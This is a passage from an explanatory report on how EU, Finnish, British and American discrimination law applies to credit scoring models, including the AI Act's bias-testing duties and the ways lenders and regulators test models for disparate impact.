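The same approach makes it difficult for a European lender to justify pricing loans by sex. Suppose 90% of a lender's male customers and 93% of its female customers repay. Under the earlier break-even formula, the lender would need to charge men 11.1% and women 7.5%. If it has equal numbers of men and women and must charge everyone the same rate, it would need to charge 9.3%. Women then pay more than their group's average risk requires, and men pay less. The lender can still charge individual women less for a better payment record, as long as it can justify any disadvantage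 to men as a group.

Langenbucher compares *Test-Achats* with *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart*, a 1978 American employment case. The employer made women pay more into a pension fund because women live longer on average, and the US Supreme Court rejected this defence too. The two legal systems therefore largely agree that a lender may not use sex just because it predicts well.

### Disadvantage by neighbourhood

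In *CHEZ*, a Bulgarian electricity company installed meters six to seven metres up on pylons throughout a mainly Roma district, where residents could not easily read them. In other districts it put them less than two metres from the ground. The company said it was trying to prevent tampering and illegal connections. Ms Nikolova, who ran a business in the district, complained of discrimination although she was not Roma.

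The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she could bring a claim, because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours. It left the final decision to the Bulgarian court but explained how to classify the practice. If ethnic origin had determined the company's decision, this was direct discrimination, even though some residents belonged to other groups. The Bulgarian court could consider several pieces of evidence:

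- The company had used high meters only in districts known to be mostly Roma.
- In other cases, it had blamed Roma for most of the tampering.
- It had produced no evidence of tampering in the district, and called the problem common knowledge.

If the practice was not direct discrimination, the company still had to justify it. EU Law Analysis (2015), a legal blog, reports that the company wanted the court to compare the district only with others that had similar levels of tampering. The court instead compared it with urban districts in general. A press summary from the Court of Justice of the European Union (2015) states that the practice seemed disproportionate even if residents had abused the meters.

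In the earlier postcode example, 800 members of group B and 200 of group A live in the south. If a lender gives applicants from the south lower scores because of the residents' ethnicity, it discriminates directly, and the 200 members of group A can complain too. If it uses postcodes only because they predict default, it has to justify the practice as proportionate.

The *CHEZ* ruling on comparisons matters just as much for credit. A lender would prefer to compare southerners only with people from areas with equally high default rates, because most of the disadvantage would then disappear. *CHEZ* suggests that a court should first compare the south with other areas, then consider default rates as part of the lender's justification. A credit model that combines postcode with each applicant's own payment record is easier to defend than the electricity company's policy, which treated all residents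 alike, including those who had never tampered with a meter.

A model that finds its own proxies is harder to classify. Langenbucher imagines a lender that removes protected characteristics but lets a black-box model choose from a huge number of other inputs, knowing that the model will find close substitutes. Lawyers usually ask whether a particular forbidden reason contributed to a decision, but here it may be impossible to separate one reason from the rest. A claim of indirect discrimination seems more promising, because the applicant could challenge the whole model as one neutral practice.

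### The Finnish credit scoring decision

The best-known European discrimination ruling on a credit score comes from Finland. In July 2015 the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man who was trying to buy building materials online. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* describes him as a Finnish speaker in his thirties from a sparsely populated rural area. He asked why he had been refused, and Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman later took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal.

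The company's scoring method used gender, age, language and place of residence. It did not assess the man's own financial situation, according to *Algorithms in credit scoring* by Equinet, the network of European equality bodies. On 21 March 2018, the tribunal found direct multiple discrimination, meaning direct discrimination on several grounds together. It prohibited the company from using the method and set a conditional fine of €100,000, payable only if the company disobeyed.

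The decision applied Finnish law, which covers age and language in credit as well as sex. Because the company had openly included these characteristics in its calculation, the tribunal did not have to decide whether a neutral input was a proxy for one of them, or how large a disparity must be before a lender has to justify it.

Svea Ekonomi later received a second order, under data protection law. Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman told it to change how it processed personal data to assess creditworthiness and to explain its automated decisions to the person who had complained (EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*). The CJEU's later judgments on credit scoring, *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, also concern data protection rather than discrimination.

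Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, has since applied the tribunal's ruling more widely. In 2020 it told banks that they are responsible for discrimination whether they score applicants themselves or buy scores from another company. They may use a prohibited characteristic only if the law provides a justification. When FIN-FSA (2026) reviewed consumer lenders, it found that some had still not checked whether the criteria in their scoring models complied with equality law.

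### The consumer credit directive

*Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) replaces the EU's 2008 rules on consumer credit. Member states had to pass national laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026, as Regulation Tomorrow (2023) reported. The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, and the European Parliament notes that it adds loans below €200 and buy-now-pay-later products. It excludes mortgages, loans to buy land or buildings, and most agreements that already existed on 20 November 2026.

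Article 6, in the text from the Council of the European Union, bars lenders from discriminating against people legally resident in the EU in the conditions for getting credit. The ban covers discrimination based on nationality, place of residence or any ground in Article 21 of the EU Charter. But lenders may offer different conditions if the differences are "duly justified by objective criteria".

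Lenders need an exception of this kind because the Charter's list includes property, and without one they might be unable to consider an applicant's savings or debts. But read literally, the exception covers every ground, including race and sex. A court would probably not let a lender use it to justify direct racial discrimination, which the older directive forbids, and *Test-Achats* makes it a weak defence for pricing by sex. It is harder to predict how a court would treat age. A lender could argue that age is an objective criterion if it predicts repayment. Unlike Regulation B, however, the newer directive does not expressly permit lenders to score age, and it sets no conditions for doing so.

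Article 18 requires the lender to assess each applicant's creditworthiness thoroughly. The assessment must serve the consumer's interest by preventing over-indebtedness, not just protect the lender from losses. The rules on data are unusually specific:

- The lender must use relevant and accurate information on income, expenses and other "financial and economic circumstances", and may use only what is necessary and proportionate for the loan.
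- It may not use the GDPR's special categories of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation.
- It may not treat social networks as a source of information.
- It may not rely exclusively on the applicant's credit history.

American law mostly prohibits certain inputs and lets lenders choose among the rest. Article 18 instead describes the kind of information that belongs in the assessment. None of the three proxies in the earlier example (postcode, usual shop and phone brand) is obviously a financial circumstance, and phone brand would be particularly hard to defend as one. The directive could therefore exclude many proxies without proof that they correlate with ethnicity.

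Gillis's objection to short lists of approved inputs also applies here. It applies less strongly than to a list limited to conventional credit records, because income and expenses can support an application from someone who has never borrowed.

The directive also restricts how a lender can close a gap in approval rates. The lender may lend only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet the obligations of the loan. Like the American rules on affordability, this rules out approving people at random to equalise the rates. It might not rule out the model that approved 16 more members of group B, of whom 12 would repay, because the directive sets no percentage for "likely" and a 75% chance of repayment arguably qualifies.

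A lender must also tell consumers when it personalises its price by automated processing. The European Union (2023) explains in the directive's preamble that member states must set a period, of at most 15 years from the end of treatment, after which insurers cannot use a past cancer diagnosis to set the terms of credit-related insurance. The ban applies even if the diagnosis would still help to predict a claim.

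### Bias checks under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats AI used to assess a person's creditworthiness or calculate their credit score as high-risk, except when it is used to detect fraud, as Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, notes. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, so it would include a typical machine-learning model but probably not a scorecard in which staff set all the points by judgement.

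Most of the duties under the AI Act apply to the provider, the firm that develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. Banks that build their own models and companies that sell scores are both providers. An American score vendor might avoid fair lending law by leaving the credit decision to its customers, but it would still be a provider under the Act.

A provider must examine its training and test data for biases that are likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The Act emphasises cases where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as in lending, where each new model learns only from applicants the lender approved earlier.

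Other duties cover risk management, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Lenders that use a high-risk credit system, whether or not they built it, must also assess its effects on fundamental rights. But the Act does not set an adverse impact ratio, a maximum gap in error rates or any other statistical limit. A provider must choose its own measures and relate them to the legal tests for direct and indirect discrimination.

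These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring. They cover a system already in use on that date only if its design later changes significantly. A bank could launch a model in November 2027 and remain outside the main duties for years. It is unclear whether retraining the same model on newer loans would count as a significant change. If it did not, the bank could keep updating the model without having to carry out the bias examination.

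The 2026 regulation also lets public bodies that enforce equality law ask the authorities that supervise AI systems for documents on a model. Those authorities can obtain the documents from the provider or the lender. An ombudsman investigating a case like the Finnish one could use this power, but a refused applicant could not.

### Testing for ethnic bias without ethnic data

A lender needs ethnicity data to compare approval rates by ethnicity, but the GDPR forbids processing such data unless an exception applies. The credit directive also bars lenders from using it to assess creditworthiness. Sex and age are easier to test because the GDPR does not class them as special categories.

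The CJEU held in 2022 that data can fall into a special category if someone could deduce sensitive information from it, so an estimate, based on name and address, that an applicant is probably Roma would need a legal basis too. The American method of making such estimates also depends on census tables of race by surname and area, and some European countries, including France, do not collect ethnicity in their census.

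The European Union addressed this conflict in Article 4a of the amended AI Act, which lets providers and lenders process special categories of data where "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. They must meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. The firm limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
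3. It controls and documents access, so that only authorised people can see the data.
4. It does not transmit the data to other parties or let them access it.
5. It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. It records why it needed the data and why nothing else would do.

The permission took effect in July 2026, well before the main duties, so that developers could start preparing. The National Law Review reported that in January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities had recommended limiting such processing to what was strictly necessary. The final text includes that standard.

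A lender might meet the first condition by showing that estimates hide a disparity, as in the earlier postcode example, where the estimated ratio was 0.86 and the true ratio was 0.78. But it can discover this only by comparing the estimates with people's actual ethnicity, which it may first need to ask a sample of customers to disclose. They can decline, because Article 4a permits a lender to process the data but does not oblige anyone to supply it.

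The fourth condition could make independent audits difficult, because an EU lender might be unable to give its data on ethnicity to an outside firm like Upstart's monitor. The lender might be able to run the auditor's tests itself and share only the totals, but the auditor would then have to trust how the lender handled the records. The lender must also delete the data, so if an applicant sues two years later, the lender may have a report of its test but be unable to repeat it.

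Article 4a mentions correcting bias as well as detecting it, which suggests that a lender may use ethnic data to compare candidate models or to train one with a disparity penalty. The lender still may not use an applicant's own ethnicity to decide that person's loan. The 2026 regulation calls bias correction a "substantial public interest". However, the article expressly creates no obligation to look for bias for lenders that are not providers of high-risk systems, so it does not require a lender that buys its scores to test them for disparities.

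### The Equality Act in Britain

The Equality Act 2010, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland, uses almost the same two tests as EU law. It protects borrowers and other users of services from discrimination based on age, disability, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex and sexual orientation. It covers marriage and civil partnership at work but not in services, so a British lender has more freedom than an American one to consider marital status.

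An applicant claiming indirect discrimination must show that a neutral criterion puts both their group and them personally at a particular disadvantage. The lender must then show that the criterion is a "proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". Since January 2024, the Equality Act 2010 has also expressly protected people outside the group who suffer substantively the same disadvantage, as Ms Nikolova did in Bulgaria.

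The UK Supreme Court made indirect discrimination claims easier to bring in *Essop v Home Office* (2017). Civil servants had to pass a general skills test to be eligible for promotion. Ethnic minority candidates and older candidates passed less often than others, and nobody knew why. The court held that the claimants had to prove that the test caused the disadvantage, but did not have to explain why it did. An employer could still argue that a candidate had failed for an unrelated reason, such as not turning up.

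*Essop* was an employment case, but the same section of the Act applies to lending. An applicant could therefore challenge an opaque credit score without identifying which input caused the disparity. They would still have to show that the score, not a later decision by staff, caused it. The plaintiffs in the Wells Fargo case would have faced this problem in Britain too.

The lender's justification would then decide the case. British courts have held that saving money is not a legitimate aim by itself, so a lender that rejected a fairer model only because it reduced profit by 5% could struggle to justify its choice. It would have a better argument if the lost profit came from loans that customers could not repay, because those defaults also harm borrowers.

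Age is the main exception, because a British lender may treat people differently by age when it provides a financial service. If it uses age to assess risk, it must rely on relevant information from a source it can reasonably trust. In the earlier scorecard example, a British lender could give applicants aged 62 and over the 40 points that its data supported, instead of the 50 that Regulation B requires. The Finnish tribunal, by contrast, listed age among the grounds on which Svea Ekonomi had discriminated.

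### The Consumer Duty and equality monitoring

British lenders must also comply with the Consumer Duty, a set of rules from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates consumer lending. Since July 2023, the duty has applied to products that are on sale. It requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, including by acting in good faith and avoiding foreseeable harm. Firms must monitor whether some groups of customers get worse outcomes than others.

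Under the FCA's guidance on the Consumer Duty, a firm might not be acting in good faith if its algorithms embed or amplify bias and produce systematically worse outcomes for some groups, unless it can justify the difference objectively. This resembles the indirect discrimination test, but the FCA can act without waiting for an applicant to complain. It can also consider groups that the Equality Act does not protect, such as people with low financial literacy. Consumers cannot sue for damages for a breach of the duty, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

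British data protection law makes it easier than EU law to test for ethnic bias. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation without consent if they need it to monitor equality of opportunity or treatment. They may not use the data for decisions about particular people, and must stop processing a person's data if that person objects in writing. Calculating approval rates by ethnic group fits this purpose well. It is less certain that a lender may train a model with the data, since the model would make decisions about individuals, though not necessarily the people whose data it was trained on.

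### How the American rules differ

Suppose the lender in the two-group example makes personal loans, and the groups are ethnic. A federal regulator in the United States would probably take no action over the lender's ratio of 0.78 without evidence of intent. A private plaintiff relying on federal law would first have to persuade a court that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact. In the EU or Britain, the applicant could challenge the disparity directly, and the lender would have to justify it.

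In the EU and Britain, the lender may be unable to defend the first model, partly because the equally accurate model with a ratio of 0.82 exists. In the United States, a rejected member of group A might cite the Justice Department's reasoning to argue that switching to that second model was discriminatory. Separate cutoffs for the two groups would be direct discrimination in Europe as well, unless they fell within the limited exceptions for positive action.

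American mortgage lenders report applicants' race and the outcomes of their applications, and analyses using this data preceded the suits against Wells Fargo and Navy Federal. The EU has no equivalent public data, so a European applicant with a stronger legal claim may have more trouble finding the statistics needed to start it.

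## How examiners and lenders test models in practice

American lenders have tested credit models for discrimination for decades, but they rarely publish the results, and examiners usually keep their findings confidential. The interview study by Black and colleagues gives the fullest account of what happens inside firms. New York's financial regulator published findings on real scoring models in 2021, and the CFPB did so in January 2025. All this evidence predates the CFPB's 2026 rule on disparate impact.

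### The interview study

Black and colleagues contacted more than 100 people and interviewed 35, from dozens of organisations, for up to an hour each. They found many interviewees through their own contacts and referrals, so the sample may lean towards specialists who take the work seriously. It includes nobody from smaller lenders or state regulators. Interviewees may also have described their firms too favourably, although many complained about how their firms work.

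Every interviewee at a lender covered by fair lending law described a team responsible for complying with it. The lenders typically start by rating each model's risk. They give the fullest tests to models that approve or price loans and lighter tests to models that affect consumers less.

To prevent disparate treatment, staff review the inputs for protected characteristics and obvious proxies, and consider whether each remaining input has an intuitive link to creditworthiness. They then check statistically whether any input is highly correlated with a protected characteristic. A former regulator said that firms often keep colour-coded lists, with red for banned inputs, yellow for those that need more analysis and green for those with a clear link to credit.

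Some lenders do much less. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes car lenders that had no adequate process for reviewing model inputs before selecting them, even though their models sometimes had more than a thousand. The lenders kept any input that seemed to add accuracy, without measuring how much it added. They had no clear business justification even for the inputs they had identified as the best predictors of protected characteristics.

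### Measuring disparities

For the riskiest models, firms also test for disparate impact. They commonly use the adverse impact ratio, the standardised mean difference and marginal effects, which in this field usually means the gap in approval rates (16 percentage points in the two-group example). They look for gaps that are statistically significant and large enough to matter.

One lawyer's firm instead compares each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate. The firm considers a model low-risk if it does not widen the historical gap between groups. In the two-group example, a model that predicted default rates of 10% for group A and 30% for group B would pass. This test roughly checks calibration, but it cannot show whether another model would predict as well with a smaller disparity.

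Most testing covers only race and sex. Lenders estimate race from names and addresses, a method that became standard after the CFPB described it in a 2014 paper. They have no comparable method for national origin or disability. They also seldom test for age, although they usually know an applicant's date of birth. An engineer said that firms had little interest in testing other characteristics because regulators seemed satisfied.

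### Who decides how much accuracy to give up

When a test reveals a disparity, most firms search for an alternative model by dropping one input at a time, and the former regulator said that companies generally go no further. A few firms instead choose from thousands of candidate models, with a performance tolerance of 1–2%. One engineer's firm trained two models against each other, which the engineer considered far more effective than dropping inputs.

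Firms have no standard way to decide how much accuracy to give up to reduce disparity. Model risk staff usually want to lose as little as possible, while fair lending staff will accept a small loss for a meaningful reduction in disparity, and the two groups negotiate. Some firms accept no loss of accuracy.

Many firms measure a model's performance with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap at any score cutoff between the share of repayers and the share of defaulters who score above it. A vendor described developers who would reject an alternative model with a KS of 0.49 because the current model had 0.50.

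The tolerance can determine whether a firm accepts the earlier alternative that approved 16 more members of group B, 12 of whom would repay. The current model approves 76% of all repayers and 16% of all defaulters, a gap of 60 points. The alternative approves 76.75% and 17%, a gap of 59.75 points. If these gaps are the two models' KS statistics, the alternative's is about 0.4% lower. A firm would accept that loss with a 1% tolerance but not with a tolerance of zero.

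Two vendors thought such strictness was inconsistent with how firms treat other losses of accuracy. Models become less accurate as customers and markets change, and a firm might let performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining. The vendors asked why a firm that accepts this loss should reject one that reduces discrimination. A developer could answer that retraining is expensive, and that a model which starts out weaker will still deteriorate later. Still, a loss of 0.4% seems small by the firm's own standards.

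Business managers normally make the final decision. The fair lending team advises them, but an executive can reject an alternative model as too expensive and accept the legal risk of keeping the original. One lawyer did not think regulators expected lenders to make unprofitable decisions. Fair lending staff therefore rely partly on persuasion, and another lawyer described asking colleagues whether they would want their grandmothers to know what the firm was doing.

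### Keeping race data away from developers

Many firms keep race data away from the people who build their models, because lawyers disagree about whether a lender may use the data to improve a model. One team develops the model, and a separate compliance team tests it. At some firms the developers may not see the test results. An engineer said that compliance staff would tell developers to change a model without giving them the analysis that might have shown them how.

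Interviewees considered this separation workable for small, simple models but inefficient for complex ones. The compliance team has to learn how a model works before testing it properly, and each failed attempt means another round of changes. One engineer said the arrangement was part of the reason for leaving a company. Some firms now let one team do both jobs, finishing the most accurate model before testing it for disparities.

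Another lender gives developers a tool that estimates a model's disparities without showing them any applicant's race. The lender limits how many times they can use it, because repeated tests reveal information about race. For example, if removing one input sharply raises Black applicants' adverse impact ratio, the developer learns that the input is linked to race.

The cap also makes a search less likely to succeed. In the earlier example, where 1% of retrained models were meaningfully less discriminatory, a developer limited to 10 attempts would have about a 10% chance of finding one. It might be better to run the search automatically and use race data only to compare finished models. Lawyers at one firm approved such a method because it kept the data separate from development.

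### Why examinations matter more than lawsuits

A lawyer at one lender said the firm worried more about regulators than about lawsuits because it had examinations "all the time". The firm searched for alternatives and documented its searches mainly to avoid an unpleasant examination. Fair lending staff could also cite published settlements when asking managers for stricter standards.

Examiners rarely told lenders exactly what to do. Black and colleagues report that several interviewees wanted a numerical threshold for acceptable performance loss, and one engineer said it would make the job easier. Others had used the lack of detailed guidance to try better methods. A threshold would make it harder for a firm to insist on no loss, but firms that already accept larger losses might treat it as a maximum.

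### The Apple Card investigation

The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) is a rare public account of how a regulator tested one lender's decisions. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit on the new card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple promoted the card, but Goldman Sachs set the credit policy and decided applications.

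The department obtained data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants who applied between the card's launch in August 2019 and the first complaints. Using regression, it found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and it found no evidence of disparate treatment or disparate impact. Goldman Sachs could also explain its decision about each person who complained to the department. Spouses who shared bank accounts often had different credit records, for instance because only one had signed the mortgage.

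The investigation provides better evidence against disparate treatment than against disparate impact. The department did not publish the overall approval rates or average credit limits for men and women, or list the factors in its regression. Controlling for credit records can also hide a disparity. Someone who uses a spouse's card as an authorised user, for example, may build a weaker credit history than the account holder. If more wives than husbands are in this position, women will tend to get lower limits, but the regression will attribute the difference to credit history. The department's report also does not mention a search for a less discriminatory model.

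The department did criticise the bank's customer service. Staff could not explain the credit limits, and customers had to wait six months to appeal. The bank dropped the waiting rule after the complaints. Apple and Goldman Sachs later introduced a program that told some refused applicants how to qualify. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had been approved for a card.

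Goldman Sachs had also tried using some applicants' history of buying Apple devices to approve people with little or no credit history. It ended the experiment because the data did not improve its predictions. The car lenders the CFPB examined, by contrast, had kept inputs without checking how much they helped.

### The January 2025 examinations

When the CFPB examined credit card lenders, its examiners compared approvals and prices across groups and found worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white applicants. They concluded that the lenders' scoring models contributed to some of these disparities.

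The examiners then searched for alternatives themselves, using open-source software designed to reduce disparities automatically and keeping each lender's credit strategy and type of algorithm. The lenders' own searches had been inadequate, and for most of the models reviewed, the examiners found potential alternatives that seemed to reduce disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well.

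The CFPB told the lenders to test their models for disparities, document the business need each model served, and set benchmarks for judging whether it met that need. It also told them to search for alternative models using methods suited to the model's complexity, and to record why they chose one model over another. The lenders had begun to follow these directions by January 2025.

The CFPB's findings support the argument that developers who look only at accuracy often miss less discriminatory models. But the CFPB did not publish the number of lenders, the size of the disparities or its standard for comparable accuracy. It also called the alternatives "potential" and did not report how they performed on later applicants.

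A lender could pass New York's test and fail the CFPB's. In the two-group example, the lender approves 76% of creditworthy applicants in each group, so New York's comparison of equally creditworthy applicants might show no problem. A CFPB examiner who built other models could still find the equally accurate one that raises the adverse impact ratio from 0.78 to 0.82.

### Which expectations survive

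The CFPB announced in its *Fair Lending Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau 2024* that it had closed all parts of open examinations that relied on disparate impact and ended its orders based on that test. It now looks for direct evidence of intentional racial discrimination with identified victims. Orrick's *CFPB's 2024 fair lending report outlines new focus in fair lending oversight* (2026) dates the announcement to 23 December 2025. The CFPB has therefore probably stopped pursuing its directions to the card lenders about alternative models, though it has not discussed those lenders specifically.

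| What the CFPB told lenders to do in January 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Check whether inputs act as proxies | Still relevant, but Regulation B now bans only intentional proxies |
| Check that the reasons given for refusals are accurate | Still relevant, because the duty to give accurate reasons remains |
| Measure disparities and search for alternatives | No longer a CFPB expectation; still relevant to mortgages and under some state laws |

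The third row of the table covers the work that examiners had encouraged most. The second row also matters because the CFPB had found that some car lenders had never checked whether their method of choosing reasons was accurate.

Banks also face fewer examinations. Ncontracts (2026), a compliance software company, reports that the CFPB has sharply cut its examinations. The FDIC now examines a well-rated bank with less than $350 million in assets about once every six years. The OCC has ended its fixed schedule of fair lending risk assessments for community banks, but still screens mortgage data for signs of intentional discrimination. The Federal Reserve's guidance includes no similar reduction.

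Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) lists New York among the states where regulators and attorneys general can still use the state's own fair lending laws. New York could therefore conduct another investigation like the one into the Apple Card.

### Do these programs reduce disparities?

No public evidence shows how much lenders' testing programs reduce disparities. Black and colleagues studied firms' practices rather than their effects on applicants. They asked engineers how often a less discriminatory model had replaced the original, but their paper gives no tally of the answers.

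The interviews suggest that results vary widely. One firm searched a broad range of models within a fixed budget. Another often skipped statistical testing for models that used ordinary credit data, because it was confident it could justify them and unsure what it would change. An interviewee who had worked as both an engineer and a regulator said that many institutions mainly wanted to show examiners a credible search rather than find a better model.

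Before launching a model that shows a disparity, a firm often prepares a memo listing the model's inputs, performance, test results and any viable alternatives, with reasons for rejecting them. Writing the memo can expose a weak justification, but a firm can also use it to defend a decision it has already made.

The CFPB's examinations are the best evidence that programs left avoidable disparities in place, since examiners found promising alternatives for most of the card models they reviewed. But staff may have reduced disparities years earlier by removing the worst inputs, and a comparison with today's models would not reveal that benefit. To measure the programs' effect, researchers would need both the models lenders rejected and the ones they used, with approval rates by group and later repayment records.

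### Testing since the 2026 rule

When the CFPB removed the disparate impact test from Regulation B, it expected some lenders to spend less on testing models and evaluating alternatives, but it had no data to estimate the savings. It acknowledged in the rule's preamble that some consumers might face more refusals or higher prices. However, it thought lenders might change little because the Fair Housing Act and state laws still applied.

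The interviews give reason to doubt the CFPB's further argument that lenders would keep reviewing their policies to find profitable customers even without liability for disparate impact. A lawyer at one lender said it would not conduct its fair lending review without the legal risk, and another lawyer warned that testing without a legal requirement could create new risks. A lender searching for profitable customers would also not necessarily look for an equally profitable model with a smaller disparity.

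In Bank Director's *AI, Executive Order Raise New Questions for Fair Lending Compliance*, written before the rule became final, Mark Wuchte of the advisory firm Baker Tilly predicted that most banks would keep testing, though some might do it less rigorously. This seems most plausible for mortgage lenders and for banks that operate in states with their own disparate impact rules. Card and car lenders that do little business in such states have less reason to continue.

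No published study appears to have measured lenders' testing since the rule took effect in July 2026. The lawsuit in NFHA (2026) may provide some evidence, because two of the plaintiffs are testing firms. To establish their right to sue, they may have to show that they have lost business, or probably will, because of the rule.
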